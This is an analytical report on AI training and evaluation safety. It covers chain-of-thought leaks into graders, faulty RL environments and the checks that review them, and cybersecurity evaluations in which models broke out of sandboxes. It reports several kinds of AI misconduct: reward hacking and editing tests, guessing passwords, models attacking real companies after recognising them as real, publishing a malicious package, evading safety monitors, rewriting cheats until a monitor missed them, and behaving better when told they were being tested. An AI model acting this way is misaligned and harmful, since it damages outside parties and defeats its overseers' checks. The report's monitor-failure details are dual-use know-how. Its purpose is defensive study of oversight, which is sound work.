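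Comparing scores with original and altered reasoning works well for strong effects but badly for weak ones. Suppose the reasoning shifts a grader's score by one point in 1% of cases, an average of 0.01 points. If repeated scores for the same attempt have a standard deviation of one point, the developer would need about 80,000 scores of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The marker test needs only one attempt to find the same leak, because it detects the text itself rather than its effect on the score. It makes sense to use the marker test wherever the text stays intact and the score comparison for components that rewrite it.

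The most reliable protection may be to remove the reasoning before any environment code runs. If the standard scoring function never receives the reasoning, an engineer who wants a grader to see it has to request it explicitly, and software can detect that request. This default also covers future environments.

### Scanning records during and after training

A test before launch covers only the code it runs. An environment might send the full transcript to a second grader only when two scores disagree, or only for very long attempts, and a short sample attempt would never reach that code. Someone may also update a shared service halfway through a three-week run.

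Software can catch these cases by comparing what each grader received with the reasoning from the same attempt. If the comparison happens before the score affects the model, the system can discard the score and pause the job. If it happens after training, as in OpenAI's first scan, the developer learns which models were affected but has to choose between retraining them and accepting the damage. A later scan can still cover years of old runs, including those that started before anyone wrote the rule, if the developer kept the graders' inputs and not just their scores.

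A simple text comparison produces false positives because the model in the bug-fixing job may write a line of code in its reasoning and then repeat it in its answer, which the grader is supposed to read. The developer can avoid many of these false positives by attaching a hidden label to the stored reasoning field, so that any code that copies the whole field also copies the label.

The two kinds of check cover different paths:

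| How reasoning reaches or affects training | Marker test before launch | Scan of stored grader inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An environment gives its grader the full transcript | Finds it | Finds it |
| A second grader reads the transcript only in rare cases | Finds it only if the test triggers that case | Finds it if the case occurred |
| Someone changes shared code during the run | Misses it unless the test runs again | Finds it after the change |
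| A component summarises the reasoning for the grader | Finds it only if the test also checks that component's input | May miss reworded text |
| A filter selects training examples by their reasoning | Misses it unless the test covers filters | Misses it unless the filter's inputs are in the records |
| The model puts its reasoning in the answer | Misses it | Finds copied text but not reworded text |
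| A penalty on answers also changes the reasoning | Misses it | Misses it |

The rule also needs exceptions for research. OpenAI had to grade chains of thought deliberately to study the effects, and Redwood Research is asking for more such experiments. Each exception should require a lock on the resulting checkpoints, so that nobody later uses a model with damaged reasoning to generate training data for a production model.

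### Routes that a simple rule misses

A training job can influence a model's chain of thought even if nothing in the job is called a grader. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate selected example transcripts. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used filters with access to the chain of thought on some of this data. If a filter rejects transcripts in which an earlier model admits to cheating, the new model has fewer admissions to imitate. A good check would therefore cover every program that decides which text a model learns from, whatever it is called.

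Models can also inherit the effect. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A check of only the latest job would miss this. The lineage records that track computation could also record whether any of a model's ancestors had their reasoning graded. This might be true of so many current models that the information would be more useful for interpreting safety tests than for refusing jobs.

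The boundary between reasoning and answer is also less clear in practice than in the code. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly for reasons other than the accidental leaks. He thinks the models do not distinguish strongly between the two fields and sometimes reason in the answer, which graders are allowed to read, so what they learn there may carry over to the chain of thought. This is a guess, but there is experimental evidence for that kind of transfer.

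The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a model that could solve a task by reading the correct answer from a variable named GROUND_TRUTH. The researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" only in the model's final output. The model almost stopped using the phrase but kept reading the variable. When the researchers instead used a second language model to judge the output, the trained model talked less about reading the checking code in both its output and its chain of thought. No chain of thought had reached the grader, so these runs would have passed every data-flow check.

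Because of such routes, Redwood Research warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, which may matter less than inherited reasoning or transfer from the output. That is a good reason to keep testing monitorability after training. The data-flow check is still worth running, because it takes little effort and prevents a mistake that both companies made repeatedly.

People can also carry information from the reasoning into training. If a monitor detects a model planning to cheat, an engineer may repair the environment, which removes the cause. The engineer may instead add training examples until the monitor stops raising flags, which may only teach the model to write less in its reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this second outcome by keeping its monitors out of training, building a small separate test that reproduces the problem, and writing the corrective training data from a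 source separate from both. A scheduler can reject a job that trains directly on the monitor's scores, but it has no record of why an engineer chose the new examples.

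## Anthropic's freeze and re-certification of training environments in 2026

Software can check whether a grader reads a model's chain of thought by tracing where that text goes. Many other faults in an RL environment lie in the task itself, such as a test that a model can pass without doing the work. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments, which it uses to train its main models, and spent about a month finding and fixing both kinds of fault.

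### How a faulty environment teaches cheating

Suppose the bug-fixing job described earlier uses an environment that runs a project's tests and gives a reward if they pass. If the model can edit the test files, it can earn the reward without fixing the bug, which researchers call reward hacking. In 1,000 attempts it might fix the bug 300 times and edit the tests 50 times, so one in seven rewards would go to cheating. Now suppose the fix needs a software library that someone forgot to install. No honest attempt can succeed, and if five attempts edit the tests, those five earn all the reward. An impossible task may therefore do more harm than a solvable one with editable tests, even if the model cheats on it less often, because training reinforces only the cheating.

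Anthropic found that some of the environments that trained Claude Mythos 5 to operate websites and applications had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. In these environments, the model tried guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other accounts' passwords and making up data. The sites were simulations, and the model reasoned that this made its actions acceptable. Such behaviour appeared in about 0.025% of its training episodes and became less common as training went on, so the rewards apparently did not reinforce it consistently.

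Cheating matters most for safety when it carries over beyond the environment where the model learned it. Anthropic's April risk update describes two ways this can happen. A model that learned to write the expected test results directly into its code may do the same for a customer. A narrow and fairly harmless fault may also generalise into different, more dangerous behaviour.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because of a mild case of unexpected generalisation. After training in environments whose instructions mentioned a reviewer, the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this and changed the environments.

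### A model trained on 80 faulty environments

To see how far the damage from exploitable environments could spread, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 of its own. Models had already cheated in some of them during real training runs, and quality reviews had found that cheating was possible in the others. Researchers then tested the trained model in simulations where another language model made up the result of every action, so the trained model could not harm any real system.

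Besides the sandbox escapes and reward tampering described earlier, the model attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and to outsiders. It also repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several publicly available models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because the public models differ from the experimental one in many other ways.

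One simulation copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face in simplified form. The model had to find a secret, which it could do only by stealing administrator credentials from a simulated package service, uploading a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, and using the access token this leaked to read private data. Under the instructions, exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. According to Anthropic, the model trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. The error bar on the 38% spans about 26% to 52%, which is consistent with roughly 50 runs. If each production model also had 50 runs, zero attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

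The experiment is good evidence that training on faulty environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It is much weaker evidence about how many faulty environments a training run can tolerate, because the researchers had picked all 80 for their faults and a normal mix contains mostly sound ones. By contrast, Anthropic reported in April that when it had tried to produce misaligned models, small changes to its production training had not readily caused coherent or subtle misalignment, though it had run those experiments on the much less capable Claude Sonnet 4 models. To set a limit, a developer would have to repeat the test with, say, 1%, 5% and 20% of faulty environments in an otherwise normal mix.

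### How review fell behind

Anthropic had been building tools to catch such behaviour since Claude Sonnet 3.7. It had not noticed that model's tendency to cheat until late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment.

Before training, Anthropic reviewed the environments for chances to cheat and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It separately checked whether any environment might encourage a model to seek power, either by rewarding goals that reached far into the real world or by making resources or influence useful for scoring well. Anthropic found no environment that scored highly on these criteria. During training, monitors checked the model's attempts at the tasks for problems the first review had missed.

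Shortly before the freeze, Anthropic tested a key component of this monitoring on realistic examples of cheating. For about 90% of the examples, the monitor detected the cheating often enough to rate it as a severe issue. It did not reliably detect a model doing only the part of a task that would be graded, or stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. It classed one attempted cheat as inefficient use of a tool. It passed another because the instructions permitted the cheat. Giving such permission is a technique called inoculation prompting, which is meant to stop the behaviour from spreading to other settings.

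Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught. A single rewrite never brought a cheat below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the cheats below that threshold. Anthropic considers this setting unrealistically hard because it does not train models against the monitor. The 90% figure may still be too high, since a test set can contain only known cheats.

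Even a perfect monitor would have left staff overloaded. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and faults were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Suppose a developer adds 100 environments a week, software flags 15, and staff can resolve 12 of those flags. After three months, 39 flags are waiting. If flagged environments stay in training until someone decides, those suspected faults shape the model in the meantime. Keeping the environments out until then only delays their use, and it gives their owners a reason to help clear the backlog.

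### The freeze and the new rules

During the freeze, Anthropic's environment quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the software the environments run on, and each environment's owners tested and repaired it. Anthropic did this partly because the accidental training on chains of thought had exposed other problems in code that had grown messy over time.

Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using in production. Models could cheat in some of them, and others were broken or misconfigured. Anthropic kept each flagged environment out of training until someone fixed it. The share of training affected may differ from this figure, because some environments supply far more episodes than others. The figure also excludes faults that nobody found.

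The work led to two lasting rules: rewards and environments must follow an agreed specification, and every repaired environment must be re-certified before it can be used in another training run. Redwood Research suspected that nobody had been responsible for checking every environment. If so, these rules would address that problem.

A specification also makes automated testing easier, since one program can then run the same tests on every environment. Anthropic's own tests are not public in detail, but a certification routine could look like this:

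```
for each environment:
    submit the owner's correct solution  -> must earn full reward
    submit no work                       -> must earn no reward
    submit a set of known cheats         -> must earn no reward
    have a strong model search for cheats
        -> any success sends the environment to a reviewer
```

The first test would have exposed the missing library in the bug-fixing example. But the owner has to define "correct" carefully, because some useful environments are impossible on purpose, and a rule against all impossible tasks would exclude them. Anthropic builds versions of ordinary tasks that are blocked by a legitimate obstacle, where the correct solution is to stop. The model is rewarded only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

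The submission hook could enforce these certificates in the same way as the results of the marker test for chains of thought, and any change to the code would cancel the certificate. A certificate should probably also lapse when a more capable model arrives, because that model may find a cheat that its predecessor could not.

### When reviewers dismiss correct flags

Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Other faults never triggered a flag. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the flags more precise.

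Such dismissals are easy to make when hazards are rare, because even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose researchers submit 10,000 jobs a week, of which 20 are hazardous, and a check catches 90% of the hazardous jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 18 hazardous jobs and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. At 15 minutes each, reading the flags takes about 54 hours a week, more than one person's full-time job.

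Ninety-two percent of the flags are false alarms. A reviewer who has just read eleven in a row will probably expect the twelfth flag to be false too, and could miss a subtle cheat because it often looks like a clever solution.

One remedy is to narrow the rule. Suppose 18 of the 20 hazardous jobs are among the 2,000 that use a new or recently changed environment, and the developer checks only those. With the same error rates, the check catches about 16 hazardous jobs and raises about 40 false flags. Another remedy is a slower second check that examines only the jobs flagged by the first. If it keeps 95% of the correct flags and clears 90% of the false ones, about 17 correct and 20 false flags reach a person. The developer can also combine the two:

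| Check | Hazardous jobs caught, of 20 | False flags for people to read | Share of flags that are right | Review time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad check | 18 | 200 | 8% | 54 hours |
| Narrower rule | 16 | 40 | 29% | 14 hours |
| Broad check, then second check | 17 | 20 | 46% | 9 hours |
| Narrower rule, then second check | 15 | 4 | 80% | 5 hours |

Each reduction in review time also reduces detection. The last arrangement misses five hazardous jobs instead of two, but it might still be an improvement if reviewers with 54 hours of flags to read would have mistakenly dismissed more than three of the other hazardous jobs. The figures also depend on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both use the same model with similar instructions, the second will tend to repeat the first one's errors.

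Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages for cases in which a model had reached the internet without permission. The first stage looked for signs such as public internet addresses and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those, which would have taken people 2.3 million hours at 15 minutes each. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents again is a useful test of the method, but it cannot show what the first stage wrongly discarded.

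A check produces a larger share of correct flags when it is run on environments instead of jobs, because faults are much more common among environments. If 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, the same check catches 90 and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 sound ones, so 83% of its flags are right. A reviewer could read all 108 in 27 hours, and each repair would protect every later job that uses the environment. False alarms are therefore a less likely explanation for the dismissals at Anthropic than they would be for a check on individual jobs, though the real false positive rate could be much higher than 2%. Reviewers may also have had too little time, or the faults may have been hard to recognise.

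A developer could require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a flag. If each reviewer wrongly dismisses one correct flag in six, and they judge independently, both will wrongly dismiss only one in 36. Under the broad check, this would add about 50 hours of work a week, since nearly all the flags are false and would need a second reading. After a second automated check, it would add about 6 hours. The developer could also measure the reviewers' accuracy directly by mixing a few known faults into each week's flags and counting how many they dismiss.

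### A gate on the environment, and its cost

The specification works mostly as a guardrail, since it doesn't require anyone to approve an environment that follows it. Re-certification is closer to a gate, because work on a repaired environment stops until the environment passes, and a person may have to settle any doubts. But re-certification applies to the environment, not to each job. If it takes four hours of staff time and 200 jobs use the environment before it next changes, that is a little over a minute of staff time per job. Researchers who use only certified environments would not have to wait.

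The freeze itself was much less selective, since it stopped changes to sound and faulty environments alike. Anthropic has not quantified the disruption. Training on existing environments could in principle continue, so the main effects were probably a month's delay to new environments and the staff time spent repairing old ones. The freeze also overlapped with a company-wide security effort that began in early April, for which Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers and moved some researchers out of model training. The effects of the freeze are therefore hard to separate from those of the security effort.

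Late detection is also expensive. At the earlier price of $3 per processor-hour, discarding three days of training on a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 processors would cost about $2.2 million, not counting staff time spent on the diagnosis.

DORA found that approvals encourage larger batches of changes, and a freeze can have the same effect. When it ends, a month of waiting changes may enter training together, making it harder to tell which one was responsible if the model starts behaving oddly. Releasing the repaired environments in stages would help.

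In August, after the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic paused training more selectively. It stopped only the higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, for several weeks, while it built a classifier to detect escape attempts. Most RL training had resumed by the end of the month, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review and others an improved classifier. This is closer to the selective gating that suits a research cluster, but it only works if someone has already sorted the environments by risk.

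### Whether the models improved

Anthropic believes its work on reward hacking in the spring is a major reason why its production models are unlikely to behave like the one it trained on 80 faulty environments. Later models do better in some of its tests. In simulated coding tasks that a model could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects reward hacking explains much of the difference between models, but it has not confirmed this.

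Another change in training could explain part of the improvement. Anthropic had early versions of environments that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, but it left them out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. It now calls this a mistake. Researchers compared the finished model with a version trained from the same midpoint on more of these environments. On a ten-point scale of how far a model distorts evidence to justify its preferred action, where lower is better, the finished model averaged about 4.1 and the other version 2.8. Certification would not have caught the omission, because it examines only the environments in the mix. A developer would also need to check the mix as a whole, for example by requiring a minimum share of environments that reward stopping.

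Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. In a letter about the July cybersecurity incidents, US Representative Casar (2026) complained that nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurances about safeguards while it withheld the logs. Outsiders face a similar difficulty with the freeze. They would want to know how many environments the 10% represents, how many flags reviewers dismissed, and how long the faulty environments stayed in training. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff, but its investigation is not an audit of the environments.

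Later models have had some outside testing. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often models cheat in environments built to tempt them. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%. But in one environment, adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence barely changed the older Fable 5.1's rate, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The results also cannot show what the environment clean-up contributed.

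If the effect is real, it also complicates certification. A developer that tests an environment by watching whether a model cheats in it may get a reassuring result because the model recognised the test. Telling the model to find every way to earn the reward without doing the task would make the result depend less on whether it thinks it is being watched.

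## Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations: checks before a run and logs after it

A test environment with a sound task and a fair grader can still be dangerous because of how its machines are connected. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, an open internet connection let Claude models break into real organisations' systems.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides secret information on a machine and the model must break in and find it. Developers use these exercises to measure how well a model can hack, so they run them without the filters that normally block hacking. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, built the exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without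 internet access, but internet access was open, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding with Irregular that neither company noticed at the time.

### Seven runs that reached real systems

In one exercise, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It continued even though its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In a third incident, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real.

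Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own on July 21. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by July 24. It searched 141,006 runs and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had attacked real systems.

The count later rose to four incidents and seven runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another outside organisation's systems. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. This discovery led to the search of 481 million transcripts described earlier.

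### Why a configuration check could have passed these runs

A submission hook that compared the network field in the job request with the model's instructions would have found no conflict and let the job start. Both would have read "no internet", because both came from the same mistaken belief.

Reading the settings on Irregular's machines might not have helped either. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that realistic exercises sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet, so an open connection was a plausible setting for one of its environments. The setting was wrong only in combination with what Anthropic had told the model, and a check of either company's settings alone could not show that.

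A test connection from inside the environment avoids this problem, but only if it starts from the right places. Mythos 5 got online at about its 30th action, using credentials it had found inside the exercise. A test from the machine where the model started, without those credentials, might have found no connection. A more thorough test could look like this:

```
network_rule = "none", or a list of permitted addresses

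from a machine known to be online:
    contact the developer's test server   -> must succeed

for each machine the model could control:
    for each login or key planted in the exercise, and with none:
        try the test server, package registries and code-hosting sites
        if any address outside network_rule answers:
            do not start: "This environment can reach the internet."

for each invented company or website name:
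    if the name exists on the real internet:
        do not start: "Choose another name."

send the model's "give up" command        -> the run must end

save the result with a fingerprint of the environment
```

The first step guards against a false pass. If the test server is down, every environment looks sealed.

The name check addresses the Opus 4.7 incident. Irregular usually checks that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company, but this time it missed a little-known domain. People register new domains constantly, so a name that was free when an engineer wrote the exercise may belong to someone by the time a model runs it.

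The "give up" check comes from the January incident. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and, unable to solve the task, tried to abandon it. The command failed because Anthropic's evaluation software was misconfigured. The model tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it looked for other ways to finish and attacked a real system. A working command would probably have ended the run before any harm occurred.

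With 20 machines, 5 sets of credentials and 10 outside addresses, the whole test makes 1,000 connection attempts. If each takes 3 seconds to fail and the program makes 50 at a time, the test finishes in a minute. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, so even its tight deadlines leave time for it.

### What a passing test leaves open

The list of permitted addresses can itself be wrong. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* describes a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testers had blocked most of the web but allowed some addresses for maintaining software packages, which left the code-hosting site GitHub reachable. The model downloaded the test's files from GitHub and read the answers. A connection test that compared the network with the list would have missed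 the problem, because the list allowed access to GitHub.

A route can also open after the test. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for an engineer to change a shared setting. Repeating the test during the run would catch some changes, but a log of outgoing connections, kept on a separate machine that the model cannot alter, would catch more.

An environment can pass an ordinary connection test and still have a flaw that lets a model escape. OpenAI's models got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to have the model look for such flaws before the evaluation, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape under close supervision. The model should have no internet access during this trial, and ideally a second sandbox should surround the first. Anthropic recommends long trials because rare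 escapes are easy to miss. If a model would escape in one run in 5,000, 100 attempts have only about a 2% chance of revealing it.

Finally, some evaluations have internet access on purpose. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, gave agents access to the live internet in July. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action, some targeting real people, across 122 attempts (quoted in Willison, 2026). A connection test would only have confirmed that the network was set up as planned. Evaluations like these need a short list of permitted addresses and a person or program monitoring what the model does with them.

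### Blocking outbound traffic by default

Under default-deny networking, a firewall blocks every outbound connection unless someone has specifically permitted it. The main advantage is that people notice mistakes quickly, because a forgotten rule breaks a job that needed the connection and the job's owner complains the same day. A rule forgotten on an open network leaves a gap that can last for months because it doesn't disrupt anyone's work.

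Anthropic set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default during the security effort that began in April, before it knew about any of these incidents. The change protected Anthropic's machines but not Irregular's. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests and does not plan to restore it until it has a new process for containing them. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that preventing such access is a matter of "basic control measures".

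Default deny removes some of the realism that Irregular says its customers need. One compromise is to put copies of the useful parts of the internet, such as a package registry, inside the sealed network. A model that published a malicious package there would show the same ability without harming anyone.

### Machines the developer does not schedule

Anthropic's scheduler could not have applied any of these rules to Irregular's machines. A submission hook receives only requests to the developer's own cluster, and admission control covers only the developer's own Kubernetes servers. If an outside company runs the environment, the scheduler may record only the computation that produces the model's output.

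The developer still controls access to the model, because an outside environment has to send requests to the model's API, the interface through which other programs use it. Anthropic's new practices for evaluators prohibit all other outside connections by default in sandboxed cyber evaluations, and require evaluators to keep the access keys outside the environment. A developer could go further by requiring a passing test result, rather than a promise to run the test, before issuing a key. Each key would cover one evaluation and expire when it ends.

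The evaluator might still test the wrong machine. To reduce that risk, the developer could supply a test program that tries to contact the developer's server. If a message arrives, the developer knows that the environment is open, even if the evaluator reported otherwise. The lack of a message is weaker evidence, because the program may never have run, so the program should also give the evaluator a one-time code to send back by another route to show that it ran.

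A fault at a shared supplier can also affect several developers at once. Willison's log includes disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Google about their own models in Irregular's tests. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Google knew by July but did not disclose it until *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September, because it believed the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. A developer that finds an open connection at a supplier should tell the supplier's other customers immediately, even if its own model did not use the connection.

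Irregular traces the fault to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. The companies may be using the word "scenario" differently, but the number of faulty scenarios determines how many environments other developers need to retest. Irregular now plans to agree in writing with its customers on each exercise's setup and assumptions. If it records these as structured fields, software could compare its version with the customer's before a run.

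### Which records made the review possible

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion. Without its own transcripts, Anthropic might never have learned of the attacks. It had kept transcripts even for runs that raised no alarm, and they included the model's instructions, its reasoning, and each action and result. The main argument for logging runs by default is that researchers who had to decide in advance which runs to record would probably have skipped a routine exercise in a supposedly sealed environment.

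Anthropic kept records but did not detect the incidents quickly. The earliest of the incidents it found in July dated from April and had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

Anthropic hasn't said how large its samples were. A random 5% sample of transcripts would have had about a 30% chance of including at least one of the seven runs. A 95% chance would have required sampling about 35% of transcripts, and reviewers would still have had to recognise the attack. Irregular saw incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

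Irregular also points out that logs of hacking exercises are full of suspicious behaviour because the task is to attack things, and most monitoring tools flag the legitimate attacks too. A connection log avoids much of this problem. In an environment that should be offline, any contact with a public address is a fault, whatever the model was trying to do. Software can easily check every run for such contact, and people would need to read only the runs where it finds any.

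The July search missed some transcripts, so the scheduler or evaluation software should also keep a list of every run, with its environment, model and outside partner. Investigators could then confirm that they had searched every run. Without that list, a search that finds three cases may have missed others in places it didn't cover.

Anthropic was also able to correct its first explanation because it had complete transcripts. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had mostly reasoned that everything was simulated. In September, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. The copies rated 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the run had clearly treated about 1% that way. The researchers also restarted the model at chosen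 points with altered evidence, which they could not have done from a summary or a few flagged excerpts. Anthropic now says it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

Outsiders have not yet published a comparable analysis. METR has an agreement with Anthropic for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend, but no METR report on the incidents appears to be public as of early December 2026. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues covered Anthropic's August risk report, not the incidents.

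### How long to keep records, and at what cost

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked companies which safeguards they require for widespread internal use of frontier models. Only one company ticked the option of logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. None ticked the options for analysing all internal use or for live monitoring. The other companies may still keep logs. One referred to its published framework, and another replied that its approach varied with the product and the type of harm. The question also concerned general internal use, so a company might keep fuller records of evaluations.

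If a developer had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, a search on July 23 would have reached back only to late June and missed the April and January runs. Keeping transcripts for a year would have covered all four incidents. It might be better to keep lineage records and graders' inputs longer, because a model's descendants can stay in use for years.

Storing transcripts costs far less than reading them. If each of the 481 million transcripts takes up 100 kilobytes, together they would fill 48 terabytes, which would cost about $1,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. If a model reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that passed the first stage of the search, at 20,000 tokens each and $5 per million tokens, the review would cost about $900,000. These prices are guesses, but the gap is so wide that it makes sense to keep nearly all the transcripts and be selective about which to read.

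Privacy is a stronger reason for limits. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier episode in which privacy controls on users' conversations kept engineers from examining the ones they needed to find bugs. Evaluation transcripts normally raise fewer concerns because the companies and people in them are invented. Staff conversations with a model can contain personal or confidential information, so a developer could reasonably delete them sooner or let only software search them.

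But the logs of a failed evaluation can contain real people's data. Opus 4.7 downloaded user records and read private chats, and the transcripts also contain working credentials and show how the model got in. An attacker who stole the transcripts could repeat the intrusions. A developer therefore needs to restrict who can open these logs, record each access, and encrypt or remove credentials once investigators have what they need. Anthropic initially published only one lightly redacted transcript, to protect the affected organisations.

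### What live monitors would have caught

After the incidents, Anthropic built a blocking classifier that reliably caught the behaviour in tests on the incident transcripts. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic designed the classifier with these incidents in mind and has not published how often the classifier stops harmless runs.

Its results with older monitors reveal more about what can go wrong. Anthropic tested auto mode, which checks the actions of its coding agents, and an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact:

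| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |
| Offline monitor with the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | Not reported | Did not flag the actions or their results |

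The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor accepted that description. It was in effect relying on a declaration, like a check that trusts the network field in a job request. With the reasoning hidden, the monitor caught this incident but missed the research model's attack, which only that model's own admission of harm had revealed. Running the monitor both ways would catch both incidents, but it would take twice the compute and produce more false positives. Giving the monitor the result of a connection test might work better, because the model's reasoning could not change that result.

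Anthropic's misuse filters would have blocked all three runs, but they would also have blocked the exercise itself. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking task.

Anthropic also now tells evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", and to list the permitted targets. The new wording still applies if someone leaves the connection open. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when reminded of the permitted targets just before a harmful action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. An instruction at the start of a run with nearly 2,000 actions may therefore have little influence by the end, so a program would have to repeat or enforce it.

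### Preventing accidental use of weaker protections

The same kind of mistake can happen in tests a developer runs internally. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none of these cases led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic has moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and resumed them.

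Anthropic plans to put its controls against accidental use of weaker protections in the service that runs models for its staff, but has not described how they will work. One possible rule would be:

```
if the request is for a model with reduced safeguards:
    require an environment ID with a current, passing connection test
    require live monitoring to be on
    otherwise: refuse, and offer the standard version
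```

Such a rule belongs in the service that runs the model because every request has to pass through it, including those from interactive sessions and outside evaluators. The rule would stop a researcher who copied an old command and forgot that it specified the unprotected version. The service would also need to check where each request came from, because otherwise a researcher could attach a valid environment ID to a request from somewhere else.

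## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident: alerts, holds and the authority to stop a run

In the incidents at Anthropic, a network was open by mistake and no alarm went off. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the network was configured as OpenAI had intended, and OpenAI's monitoring had raised alerts on June 27 and July 5. The evaluation continued anyway, apart from a pause of about two days.

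The models were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that each require a working attack on a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes and, as is usual for such tests, without the safeguards it applies to customer use. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of similar size, played a smaller part. The models used a previously unknown flaw in a shared service to get past the network limits, then attacked Hugging Face to find a way to cheat on the test.

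### Signals and decisions

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 gives most of the sequence:

| Date | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert still did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
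| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw they had found |
| July 7 | None reported | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
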